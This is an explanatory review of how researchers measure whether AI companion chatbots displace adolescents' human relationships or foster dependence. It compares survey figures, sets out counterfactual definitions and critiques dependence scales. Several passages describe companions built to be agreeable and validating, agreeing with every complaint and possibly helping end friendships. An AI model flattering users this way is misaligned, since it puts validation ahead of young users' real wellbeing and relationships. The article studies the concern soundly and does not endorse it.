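# Measuring whether AI companions make adolescents dependent or displace their human relationships

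## What AI companions are and how many adolescents use them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for ongoing personal conversation, or one that someone uses that way. It runs on a large language model, the same kind of program that writes essays and computer code, usually with a name, a personality and some memory of earlier conversations added. These chatbots have become an ordinary part of teenage life within a few years, and parents and lawmakers have begun to ask how they affect the friendships and family ties that teenagers would otherwise rely on.

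Companion apps sell an ongoing relationship with a chatbot. On Replika, a user creates and names one companion and may talk to it for years. Character.AI offers a huge number of characters, many written by other users, so a teenager can chat with a film villain or an invented boyfriend. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, noted that Character.AI was then open to children as young as 13, and that platforms with a stated minimum age of 18 relied on users to report their age truthfully. Social media companies have also added chatbots to apps that teenagers already use. Snapchat's My AI appears in the same list as the user's chats with friends. Makers of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT sell them for answering questions and getting work done, but a teenager can also use them to talk about a breakup. Companionship use means turning to any chatbot, including ChatGPT,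 for company, friendship, romance or emotional support.

Adolescence runs roughly from age 10 to 19. Children enter it with their parents at the centre of their social lives, and by the end friends and partners have taken over much of that role. They make this change largely through practice, by confiding in a friend and finding out whether the friend keeps the secret, quarrelling and making up, and learning to take a refusal. Family remains important throughout. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 56% of American children aged 9 to 17 said they would go first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% said a friend, and 5% said an AI chatbot. A chatbot is available at any hour and seldom acts offended, so it can offer some of the comfort of a friend with little of the practice. This is one reason some researchers expect adolescents to be at more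 risk than adults.

Displacement is a reduction, caused by AI use, in human contact or in what that contact provides. Dependence is use that a person has trouble controlling, finds distressing to lose and continues despite harm. A teenager could experience either without the other. Studying either one requires some idea of how many adolescents use chatbots for company, and how much, but the published figures vary greatly.

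### The 72% figure

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families and recommends against AI companions for anyone under 18. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey, questioning 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Robb and Mann reported that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

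The result depends heavily on how the teenagers understood the question. They first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It named Character.AI and Replika, but also included ChatGPT and Claude when people use them as companions. Its first example of use was chatting about your day or anything on your mind. The definition excluded homework helpers, but Robb and Mann acknowledge that some respondents may have counted their homework sessions with ChatGPT anyway, which would inflate the result.

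Answers to the survey's follow-up question suggest that many did. The question asked how teenagers use or view AI companions and allowed several answers. Only 33% of all the teenagers chose any social purpose: 18% practised conversation, 12% sought emotional or mental health support, 12% role-played, 9% had a friend or best friend and 8% flirted or had a romance, while 46% regarded the companion as a tool or program. More than half of the 72% therefore reported no social use, although AI companions are defined by their social purpose.

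The companion figure is even harder to reconcile with a survey by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. A few months later, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of US teenagers of the same ages used any AI chatbot. Companions are a subset of chatbots, so the share of teenagers who use companions cannot be higher than the share who use chatbots. Sampling error (4.2 percentage points in one survey, 3.3 in the other) does not comfortably close the gap. Part of the gap may be due to Pew's use of the present tense, since a teenager who tried a chatbot once and gave up might well answer no to "Do you ever use" one. The rest probably reflects how loosely respondents read the word "companion".

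Another result from the Common Sense Media survey bears more directly on displacement. It covers only the 758 teenagers who used AI companions, a detail often left out when the result is cited. Of these users, 33% had at some point taken an important or serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person: 17% once or twice, 12% occasionally and 4% frequently. As a share of all teenagers surveyed, about 24% had ever done so and 3% did so frequently. The question doesn't establish whether they would otherwise have told a friend or told nobody.

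Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, 13% spent about equal time with each, and 6% spent more time with AI companions. So 19% of users, or around 14% of all teenagers, spent at least as much time with AI companions as with friends. Some of them may spend very little time with either.

Of all 1,060 survey respondents, 67% rated conversations with AI companions as less satisfying than those with real friends, and 31% rated them as equally or more satisfying. But 28% of respondents had never used an AI companion, so a good number of these ratings were not based on experience.

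### What other surveys asked

McClain and colleagues avoided the word "companion" and asked chatbot users whether they had ever used one for each of several purposes. Of these users, 18% had used one for emotional support or advice and 25% for casual conversation, or 12% and 16% of all teenagers. The 12% matches the share in the Common Sense Media survey who picked emotional or mental health support. This is somewhat reassuring, because the two surveys give different figures for how many teenagers use companions but similar figures when the question is more specific.

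A survey of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, produced a much higher number. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) reported that 42% of the students said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, and 19% said they or a friend had used it for a romantic relationship.

For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 2,850 teenagers in the US, Brazil and France who had already used a chatbot. In the US, 30% used chatbots often or almost always to socialise, compared with 34% in Brazil and 13% in France. The figures for expressing thoughts and feelings were almost identical (31%, 34% and 14%). Among the American teenagers, 46% of boys and 33% of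 girls saw a chatbot as a potential friend.

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, ran the largest of the US surveys, with 3,466 teenagers. Florida Atlantic University's press release for their 2026 paper, titled *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, reports that 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot at least once or twice. Of those users, 60.1% cited friendship as a reason, 49.2% cited emotional or mental health support, and more than a third had turned to a chatbot for romantic companionship. The release is inconsistent about daily use, giving 11.4% for "every day or nearly every day" and later about 1 in 20 for daily.

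Few surveys have been repeated in a way that would show a trend. Common Sense Media's 2026 census cannot update the 72% because it included younger children and defined AI much more broadly, counting the summaries at the top of search results. It found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 13% at least weekly. The clearest comparison over time comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21. According to RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% had sought advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year before. With growth that fast, surveys from early 2025 and spring 2026 would produce different results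 even if their wording were the same.

For *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) logged what 6,488 children and teenagers did on their own devices instead of giving them a questionnaire.

| Study | Ages and sample | Question or measure | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 13–17, US, 1,060; spring 2025 | How often they interact with AI companions (broad definition) | All teens | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily |
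| Robb and Mann | Same survey | Ever chose an AI companion over a real person for something important or serious | Companion users (758) | 33% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17, US, 1,458; autumn 2025 | Ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice; for casual conversation | All teens | 12%; 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | Same survey | Same items | Chatbot users (894) | 18%; 25% |
| Laird and colleagues | Grades 9–12, US, 1,030; school year 2024–25 | Whether they or a friend used AI as a friend or companion; for a romantic relationship | All students | 42%; 19% |
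| Bickham and colleagues | 13–17, US, Brazil and France, about 2,850; late 2025 | Use chatbots "often" or "almost always" to socialise | Chatbot users | US 30%; Brazil 34%; France 13% |
| Hinduja and Patchin, from Florida Atlantic University | 13–17, US, 3,466; published 2026 | Ever used a conversational chatbot | All teens | 60.2% |
| Hinduja and Patchin, from Florida Atlantic University | Same survey | Reasons for use: friendship; emotional or mental health support | Chatbot users | 60.1%; 49.2% |
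| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, US; published 2026 | Used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | All respondents | 19.2%, from 13.1% a year earlier |
| Common Sense Media census | 9–17, US, 1,204; March 2026 | Ever use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | AI users (1,032) | 37% |
| Maheux and colleagues | 4–17, US, 6,488; September 2024 to April 2025 | Use of generative AI apps, logged on the device | All monitored youth | 31.9%; 42.0% at 13–14; 50.4% at 15–17 |

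### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread arises because some percentages are of chatbot users rather than of all teenagers. When non-users are included, Hinduja and Patchin's 60.1% for friendship becomes about 36% of all teenagers, and their 49.2% for emotional support becomes about 30%. The census figure of 37% falls less, to about 32% of all children surveyed, because nearly everyone counts as an AI user under its definition.

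The 42% from Laird and colleagues needs a different correction because the survey question covered "you or a friend". Suppose that one student in ten has used AI as a companion, that each respondent knows the habits of four friends, and that use is independent among the five. The chance that at least one of them has used AI this way would then be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. On the same assumptions, the 19% for romance would require a personal rate of only about 4%. Friends tend to behave alike and may hide their use from one another, so these calculations are not estimates, but they show that 42% is compatible with a personal rate not far from Pew's.

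Estimates of use depend on how the question is worded, even within the same sample. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of US adults, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The first category is broader because "advice" could include asking how to phrase an apology. Fewer people report using chatbots for companionship, which means admitting to something closer to a relationship.

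Some of the disagreement remains after these adjustments. Hinduja and Patchin's 49.2% and Pew's 18% both concern emotional support among US chatbot users aged 13 to 17. Bickham and colleagues found that 30% of American users socialised with chatbots *frequently*, while Pew found that 25% had *ever* used one for casual conversation. Both figures cannot be true of the same population if socialising and casual conversation mean the same thing. Differences in sampling may contribute to these gaps. Careless answering may too, since a respondent who clicks yes to everything on a list raises the figure for every item, but nothing published so far establishes the cause.

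Pew's sample is sounder than most because Ipsos, the firm that ran the survey, recruits its panel by random selection from postal addresses. But the survey reached teenagers through their parents, and in about a fifth of eligible households the parent did not agree to let the researchers contact the child. Teenagers who take part with a parent's permission may also keep some things to themselves, since most of the young people in the RAND study who had turned to a chatbot for help had told no one. Parents underestimate chatbot use. In the Pew survey, 51% thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Pew's figure of 12% is therefore a sensible starting point for the share of US teenagers who had gone to a chatbot for emotional support by late 2025, though it is more likely too low than too high and is now out of date.

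### Use logged on devices

Self-reports of this kind can err in either direction, because teenagers forget, guess at frequencies, and shade their answers towards what seems respectable. Maheux and colleagues avoided these errors by using logged data from Aura, a commercial monitoring app that parents install on a child's devices. Its custom keyboard records when the child types into an app, and for ChatGPT the team could also use network traffic. Five of the study's eight authors worked for the company that makes the app.

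Between September 2024 and April 2025, half of the 15- to 17-year-olds used a generative AI app at least once, as did 42% of those aged 13 and 14 and a fifth of those aged 10 to 12. In an earlier national poll, 51% of 13- to 18-year-olds reported using such tools, and Maheux and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that their sample was not badly skewed. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the logs miss anything a child does in a web browser or by voice and so should show less use than a poll that counts everything. The logs and the poll also cover different children. To test self-report properly, researchers would need to ask the monitored teenagers how much they think they use chatbots and compare the answers with their logs. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

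In the keyboard logs, median use among the 2,072 young people who used any generative AI app was 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds. The mean was 2.37 minutes, thirteen times the median, because a few used these apps heavily, and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. On average, the group spent 1.5 minutes on generative AI apps for every 100 minutes on social apps. The keyboard registers only typing, so the logs probably miss most of the time spent reading replies. Even so, most of these children used the apps too little to displace much time with friends.

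Seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users were sold for companionship. PolyBuzz had 172 users, Character.AI had 128, and the other five had 123 between them. That is at most 423 children, or 6.5% of the sample, since some may have used more than one. Even if all of them were between 13 and 17, they would make up only 12.5% of that age group, far below 72%. Some of the gap must be companionship use of ChatGPT, which 79% of the AI users in the logs had opened, for purposes that the study did not record. Some will be use inside social media, because the team counted only apps whose main purpose is generative AI, which excludes My AI. Families who pay for monitoring may also have children who use companion apps less, or who use them on another device.

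The uneven distribution of use also makes surveys less informative. If displacement and dependence occur mainly among heavy users, a general survey will include few of the affected teenagers. In the Common Sense Media survey, 1% of the 758 companion users, or about eight people, said they spent much more time with AI companions than with friends.

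## Displacement: what it means to replace human contact

To find out whether a companion displaces human contact, researchers have to compare a teenager's life with it to the life the same teenager would have had without it. A few teenagers told Common Sense Media that they spent much more time with AI than with friends, but this doesn't show that companions had replaced their friends. Some of them may have had few friends to begin with, and might otherwise have spent the same evenings watching television.

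### The missing half of the comparison

Let H be the amount of human contact a girl has, say in minutes a day over a school term. H(1) is the amount she has if she uses an AI companion, and H(0) is the amount she would have if she did not. The companion's effect on her human contact is

H(1) − H(0).

If the result is negative, the companion displaces human contact. If it is zero or positive, the companion is a supplement.

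Nobody can observe both quantities for one person. Once the girl has spent the term with the companion, researchers can't measure H(0), the contact she would have had without it. Her contact in the previous term is a poor substitute, because she may also have changed schools or fallen out with her best friend in the month she downloaded the app, and that may be why she downloaded it. A classmate who doesn't use a companion is a poor substitute too, because she is a different person with different friends. Researchers can at most estimate the average of H(1) − H(0) over many people, and for that they need a comparison group whose contact shows what the users' contact would have been without the companion.

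Such a group can be hard to keep. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial that recruited Pittsburgh households that had recently bought a computer, gave a random half of them free home internet service, and paid the other half $225 instead. Within six months, 84% of the households without the free service had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those with it. Because access differed by only 10 percentage points, any effect of the internet would have shown up at about a tenth of its real size, and the team abandoned the comparison. A trial of AI companions could fail in the same way, since a teenager who agrees to stay off Character.AI can still open ChatGPT. Researchers also have to decide whether H(0) excludes only companion apps or any chatbot used for company, because the amount of human contact might differ between the two.

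Comparing users with non-users is even harder when they are friends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living with AI Companions* that when people turn from their friends to an AI, the friends lose contact too. A girl who has never opened a companion app can lose her Friday evenings with her best friend because the friend is using one. A study that compared the two girls would miss this displacement, because both would have lost the same contact and the difference between them would be zero.

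### Time, function and practice

The simplest thing a companion can displace is time. Suppose a girl talks to one for 40 minutes a day, and that without it she would spend 30 of those minutes on videos and 10 with friends. If she would otherwise have had an hour a day with friends, H(0) is 60 and H(1) is 50. Dividing the lost contact by the AI use gives a time displacement rate:

(H(0) − H(1)) / minutes of AI use = (60 − 50) / 40 = 0.25.

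A displacement rate of 1 would mean that an adolescent would otherwise have spent every minute with the companion with people instead, and a negative rate would mean that she spent more time with people because of the companion.

Wallsten (2015), in *What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?*, estimated rates like this for online leisure, using about 124,000 one-day time diaries collected from Americans aged 15 and over between 2003 and 2011. The approach came from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that the railways contributed to growth only through their advantage over the ships and other transport they replaced. Each minute of online leisure was associated with 0.05 fewer minutes of socialising offline, 0.12 fewer minutes of television and films, and 0.27 fewer minutes of work. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, it was also associated with 0.3 fewer minutes of education. Each person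 filled in only one diary, so these are correlations between different people, and those who spend more time online may differ from others in many ways.

The rate matters less when use is very light. Maheux and colleagues logged an average of 2.37 minutes a day among young users of AI apps. At a rate of 0.25, the average user would lose about 36 seconds of human contact a day, while the heaviest user, at nearly three hours a day, would lose about 45 minutes.

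Some minutes also matter more than others. If the girl in the example instead gave up 35 minutes of videos and five minutes with her father, the displacement rate would fall by half, to 0.125. But those five minutes after supper might have been the only time in the day when she told either parent what was worrying her. She would still see her father at meals and in the car, so a time diary would barely change, but he would no longer hear that she dreads going to school. The companion would have displaced her father's function as the person she confides in.

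Practical help can also shift from people to chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. They suggest that someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may lose an occasion to talk to a relative. They also consider that AI could instead leave more time for seeing people by getting chores done faster.

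Practice is the hardest of the three to measure because adolescents can miss out on learning to handle a quarrel while spending as much time with friends as before. A boy whose friend has annoyed him might complain to an AI companion every night until the irritation passes, and never learn to raise the problem with the friend. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2025) that human interaction naturally includes disagreement and friction, whereas developers make companions to "be agreeable and validating".

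The nearest evidence on practice comes from older technology. *Longitudinal Effects of Digital Interactions on Adolescent Social Competence* surveyed 2,500 adolescents aged 11 to 16 three times between June 2021 and June 2022. Changes in how often they talked online, whether to friends or to people they knew only from the internet, did not predict changes in their social self-efficacy (their confidence in handling social situations). This is only mildly reassuring about companions, because all of those conversations were with people, who could take offence. A companion that praises everything might also raise adolescents' confidence without improving their social skills.

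A companion may even provide some practice in communicating. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Some said the relationship had made them better at communicating, but the interviewers did not ask their human partners whether they agreed.

### Three hypotheses from the internet debate

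Researchers had much the same argument about the internet a generation ago. In *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents*, Valkenburg and Peter (2009) describe the critics' case. Critics argued that the internet draws adolescents into superficial relationships with strangers, which do them less good than their existing relationships, and that this takes time away from friends and family. Adolescents therefore end up less connected and less happy. The displacement hypothesis about AI makes the same argument, with a companion in place of the strangers. Both premises are needed to conclude that adolescents are worse off. If an adolescent talks to a companion only during time she would have spent watching videos, she loses no human contact. And if talking to it did her as much good as talking to a friend, she could lose human contact without being worse off.

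The rival view is that talking online supplements human contact. Its stronger form, the stimulation hypothesis, is that talking online increases the time adolescents spend with their friends. *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) points out that this is the only link on which it differs from the displacement hypothesis, in which talking online reduces that time. In both hypotheses, more time with friends improves friendships, and better friendships make adolescents happier.

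The compensation hypothesis holds that socially anxious or isolated adolescents go online because they find it hard to get what they need face to face. Kiesler and colleagues used the same word for a different claim, that introverted and poorly supported people *gain* the most from being online. They added that people with good relationships might be worse off for it, and compared them to cancer patients with supportive spouses, whom peer support groups can harm. The first claim could be true and the second false, since lonely teenagers might use a companion the most and get nothing from it. It is clearer to use the word only for the first claim, about who turns to AI and why.

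Early evidence on internet use favoured displacement. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first year or two online. Heavier users talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles and became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that participants used the internet largely to communicate, which usually does people good.

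Kiesler and colleagues report that nearly all of these associations had disappeared when the team returned to the original families, two to three years after the families first went online, although heavier users still reported more stress. In a new sample of 446 people in 1998–99, those who used the internet more had slightly more face-to-face contact. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall, almost entirely among adults. Outgoing people became less lonely the more they used the internet, while introverts became lonelier, a pattern the team called "rich get richer".

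Valkenburg and Peter tested the displacement and stimulation hypotheses against each other in a 2005 survey of 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds. The results for instant messaging supported the stimulation hypothesis. Adolescents who messaged 1 standard deviation (SD, a measure of the spread in a sample) more spent 0.15 SD more time with friends. Each additional SD of time with friends was associated with 0.32 SD higher friendship quality, and each additional SD of friendship quality with 0.16 SD greater well-being. Multiplying these links gives an increase in well-being of less than 0.01 SD, or about 0.03 SD including the benefit of seeing friends that does not depend on friendship quality. An SD of messaging in this sample was about 21 hours a week, so the estimated increase per hour was very small. The survey also took place at a single point in time, and Valkenburg and Peter acknowledge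 that sociable teenagers may simply message more.

Public chatrooms had no measurable link with time spent with friends. They probably differed from messaging because adolescents used them less to talk to existing friends. 91% often or always used messaging for this, compared with 37% for chatrooms. In a separate survey of 816 adolescents, *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) found that a negative link between online communication and well-being disappeared after adjusting for closeness to friends and talking with strangers.

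Later research on social media has given less support to the displacement hypothesis. Hall and Liu (2022), in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, found very little direct or causal evidence that social media takes time from face-to-face contact, and concluded that it most likely displaces other media. According to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022), Hall charted official time-use data from the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, and began falling well before social media arrived.

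The decline began too early for social media to have started it, and Hall suspects long hours of work and commuting. Social media may still have contributed later, because we can't tell from a national trend what people would have done without it. Zhao and colleagues cite trials in which people who gave up social media did more with others offline, which is better evidence of its effect than national averages.

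### How far the precedent reaches

This history is weak evidence that early alarm about AI companions will be followed by a similar recovery. Valkenburg and Peter, in their 2009 review, explain the recovery by a change that has no counterpart here. In the mid-1990s, most people's friends were not online. Once they were, going online became a way to reach them, and the benefits appeared only among adolescents who talked mainly with people they already knew. If all of a girl's friends join Character.AI, her companion there is still not one of them. In this respect, a companion is closer to a chatroom than to instant messaging, although chatrooms did connect users with other people.

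Kiesler and colleagues were less sure why the harm faded. By the follow-up, the families' friends had come online, but the families had also had time to get used to the internet, and the study could not separate the two effects. If familiarity was the reason, early harm from AI companions might fade too.

AI companions could still supplement human contact, but they would have to do it in a different way from messaging. A companion might help a shy boy rehearse asking someone to the cinema, calm a girl down before she talks to her mother, or suggest that she ring a friend. These effects are plausible, but each needs its own evidence, because the results for messaging don't support them.

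### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Suppose a survey finds that teenagers who use companions spend less time with friends than those who don't. Displacement would produce this result, but so would compensation. The result could even occur if companions increased the time users spend with friends. Imagine isolated teenagers who would spend 20 minutes a day with friends without a companion, but spend 30 because a companion encouraged them. Their classmates, who use no AI, spend 90. The survey would show users spending an hour less with friends than non-users, even though H(1) − H(0) is plus 10 minutes for every user.

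To separate the hypotheses, researchers need to see what happens to contact when AI use starts or stops.

| Hypothesis | Human contact before AI use | Change after use begins, against similar non-users | Change if users stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | May be high or low | Falls | Rises |
| Supplement | May be high or low | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Compensation | Already low | No prediction | No prediction |

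The compensation row is mostly empty because compensation explains who starts using a companion. It is compatible with either of the other two accounts. For example, a teenager who turns to a companion because she is lonely may then spend even less time with people.

The observations in the last column can support displacement more strongly than they can rule it out. If human contact rises when a randomly chosen group of users stops using the companion, that is strong evidence of displacement. If it doesn't rise, displacement may still have happened, since a girl who has neglected her friends for a year may find that they no longer invite her. To test whether the companion has replaced the function of human contact, rather than the time spent on it, researchers would have to ask her whom she told about the last thing that upset her, and whether she confided in someone else before she began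 using the companion.

### Survey answers that resemble displacement

Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), quotes the group's chief executive, James Steyer, describing a generation that is "replacing" human connection. Robb, who worked on the survey, told Education Week that it was too soon to ring the "doomsday bell", but he found it worrying that so many companion users had taken a serious matter to AI instead of a person. Neither that finding nor the survey's question about satisfaction measures displacement.

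Of the teenagers surveyed, 10% found AI chats more satisfying than human conversations and 21% found them about equally satisfying, according to FOX 13 News' *31% of teens find AI chats "as satisfying or more satisfying" than human conversations* (2025). Education Week misreported this as about one in three teenage users finding time with companions more satisfying than time with friends. The correct figures compare satisfaction but don't measure how much time teenagers spend with companions or friends. A boy may enjoy his companion as much as his friends and still see them as often as before. Another may enjoy his companion much less than his friends but talk to it all evening because it is available and they are busy.

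Asking teenagers whether they have chosen AI over a person for something serious comes closer to measuring displacement, since the question concerns function and its wording implies that a person was available. But the answers don't show how often AI replaced a conversation with a person. Suppose 100 teenagers say they have made this choice. Perhaps 60 would otherwise have told nobody, and 25 worked out what to say with the AI and told a friend the next day. Only the other 15 would have confided in someone but didn't because they used AI. The survey result would be the same if those numbers were 10, 10 and 80.

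The reassuring answers don't measure displacement any better. In Robb and Mann's survey, a large majority of users said they spent more time with friends than with AI companions. A girl whose time with friends had dropped from three hours a day to one would still be in that majority if she spent 40 minutes a day with a companion.

Alternatively, researchers can ask users directly how the companion has affected their relationships. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveying 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They separately analysed 30 students who said Replika had stopped them attempting suicide. Of the rest, 23% said it stimulated their human relationships, 8% said it displaced them, and 69% reported neither. The students' answers are guesses at H(0), because they would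 have to know what their social lives would have been like without Replika to answer accurately. They had also kept using the app, so they may have been inclined to think well of it.

### When less contact is not a loss

H counts a minute with a bully the same as a minute with a kind friend. If a boy spends his evenings with an AI companion instead of with a girlfriend who reads his messages and threatens him, the companion has displaced human contact, but he is probably better off, so it seems wrong to call this a loss. Measuring harm therefore requires knowing which contact disappeared as well as how much.

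An adolescent who is upset may misjudge which relationships are harmful. A quarrel with a best friend can feel like the end of the friendship, and a companion that agrees with every complaint may help to end it. Repairing such quarrels is the social practice that a companion is most likely to displace. When a home really is dangerous, a companion may displace someone who could help rather than the harmful relationship. For example, a girl who is afraid of her stepfather may tell a chatbot instead of a teacher who could get her out.

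If a teenager has nobody to confide in throughout the period over which H is measured, H(0) is zero and a companion cannot make H(1) lower. But loneliness is unpleasant and pushes people to look for company, so a companion that eases it can leave a teenager with fewer relationships over a longer period. Suppose a companion eases a boy's loneliness just enough that he doesn't join the chess club in January. He loses no human contact that week, but by the end of the year he has missed out on the friends he would have made there. If the companion instead gives him the confidence to join, its effect over the year is positive.

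Participants in Chen and Hiniker's interviews said that their AI relationships had given them the confidence to wait for a human partner who would treat them well, and also that they had become less interested in finding one. Either way, the young person is not dating for now, and researchers cannot tell from an interview whom they would have met without the AI.

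## Dependence: how it differs from heavy use and attachment

Dependence concerns a teenager's control over her own use of an AI companion, so she can become dependent without the companion displacing any of her contact with other people. For example, she might see her friends as often as ever but still stay up until three every morning talking to a character she has twice tried to delete.

A person counts as dependent only if all three parts of the definition apply: trouble controlling use, distress at losing it, and continued use despite harm. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) use almost the same criteria for "problematic use" in their review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. They list loss of control, impaired functioning, distress, and continued use despite bad consequences. Neither list includes hours of use.

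### Heavy use, habit, attachment and reliance

Heavy use is a large amount of use, whatever the reason. Someone who can't stop will tend to spend many hours with a chatbot, but so will a teenager who happily writes long stories with one every weekend. A habit is something a person does with little thought in response to a cue, such as opening an app on the school bus. Habits can form around products with no emotional content, and in one randomised experiment word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

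Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular companion. It is easy to confuse with dependence because both make a loss painful. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. The users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. People grieve like this for friends too, and we don't usually conclude that they were dependent on the friend in any worrying sense. On its own, distress at a loss is therefore weak evidence of dependence.

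Emotional reliance means turning to the AI as a main source of comfort or guidance. A girl who takes every worry to a chatbot may still get what she wants in ten minutes and close the app without difficulty.

Relying on AI for schoolwork is also different from depending on a companion. A boy who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may panic if the site fails the night before a deadline, may have tried to write without it and given up, and may be learning less because he relies on it. He could meet all three parts of the definition, but he depends on ChatGPT as a writing tool, which doesn't show whether he is lonely or whom he confides in.

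### Three difficult cases

Suppose a boy role-plays on Character.AI for two hours every day. Before his exams he stops for three weeks, misses it a little and sleeps normally. He is a heavy user, probably with a habit and perhaps with some attachment to his characters, but he isn't dependent. If he had tried to stop for the exams and failed, and his marks had suffered, the same two hours a day would suggest dependence. A log of his minutes from before he tried to stop would look the same in both cases.

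Suppose a girl uses a companion for ten minutes before bed and panics when the service is down. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports such a panic, in a Reddit post about a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. The girl relies on her companion emotionally and would be distressed to lose it, but she does not meet the definition of dependence because she has no evident trouble limiting her use and it does her no obvious harm.

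That verdict isn't very reassuring. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) found a post by someone asking, during an outage, how to hold back suicidal thoughts. A teenager in that position needs help whatever the right label is, and a study limited to heavy users could miss her.

The hardest case is an isolated boy whose only confidant is a chatbot. He is emotionally reliant almost by definition. It is harder to say whether he is dependent, because he has never had a reason to stop, so neither he nor anyone else knows whether he could. Whether his use harms him depends, as with displacement, on the life he would have had without the chatbot, so his own answer to a question about harm is partly a guess. The chatbot may be helping if he would otherwise have told nobody about his problems, but it may be doing harm if he would have gone to the school counsellor by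 now.

### How researchers build the scales

Most studies measure dependence by asking people how much they agree with a short list of statements and then adding up or averaging the answers. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on chatbots and mental health harms, 36 of which were about dependence. They found that researchers had either adapted existing scales for smartphone, internet or social media addiction or written their own.

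The best-known model behind the addiction scales, by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, has six components. In a user of an AI companion, these are thinking about it constantly (salience), using it to feel better (mood modification), needing more and more of it for the same effect (tolerance), feeling bad without it (withdrawal), quarreling over it or neglecting other things for it (conflict), and going back to it after quitting (relapse). Some scales also measure craving.

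In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) used this approach with Chinese adolescents. They adapted five items from smartphone addiction scales, on feeling dependent, excessive use, harm to studies and relationships, withdrawal, and loss of control. The last three correspond well to the three parts of the definition above. But the items refer to "AI" in general, so the boy who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a girl who is in love with a character could both agree with all five.

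Other researchers adapt measures of human relationships. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the craving items from a questionnaire about emotional dependence on a partner, replaced the partner with AI, and gave the result to 1,589 Chinese students with an average age of 14.6. They say their scale doesn't measure addiction or problematic use, which would usually involve impaired control or functioning. A high score is closer to attachment or emotional reliance, even though the scale has "dependence" in its name.

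Yang and colleagues also tested whether their scale measured anything distinct. Its correlation with a short-video addiction scale was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since watching clips and confiding in a chatbot are very different activities. A harder test would be whether the scale differs from a count of how often students use AI, or from a measure of problematic AI use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown this.

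A third approach is to write items specifically for chatbots. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, gave 395 Chinese adults an eight-item scale covering reliance on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions. They sensibly warn that a high score is not the same as frequent use, productive use, addiction or problematic use. But the score is still hard to interpret, because someone who relies on a chatbot for information and someone who relies on it for emotional support could get the same total.

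One of Diel and colleagues' main criticisms of the field is this mixing of emotional and functional dependence. They also object that scales built around relationships can measure a strong bond without measuring any sign of dependence. They found no scale that focused on the relationship with the chatbot and also had validated items for symptoms such as withdrawal and craving. No one had compared scores with a clinician's assessment or with an account from someone who knew the person.

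High reliability means that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. That would also be true of five questions about enjoying football, so high reliability doesn't resolve these criticisms.

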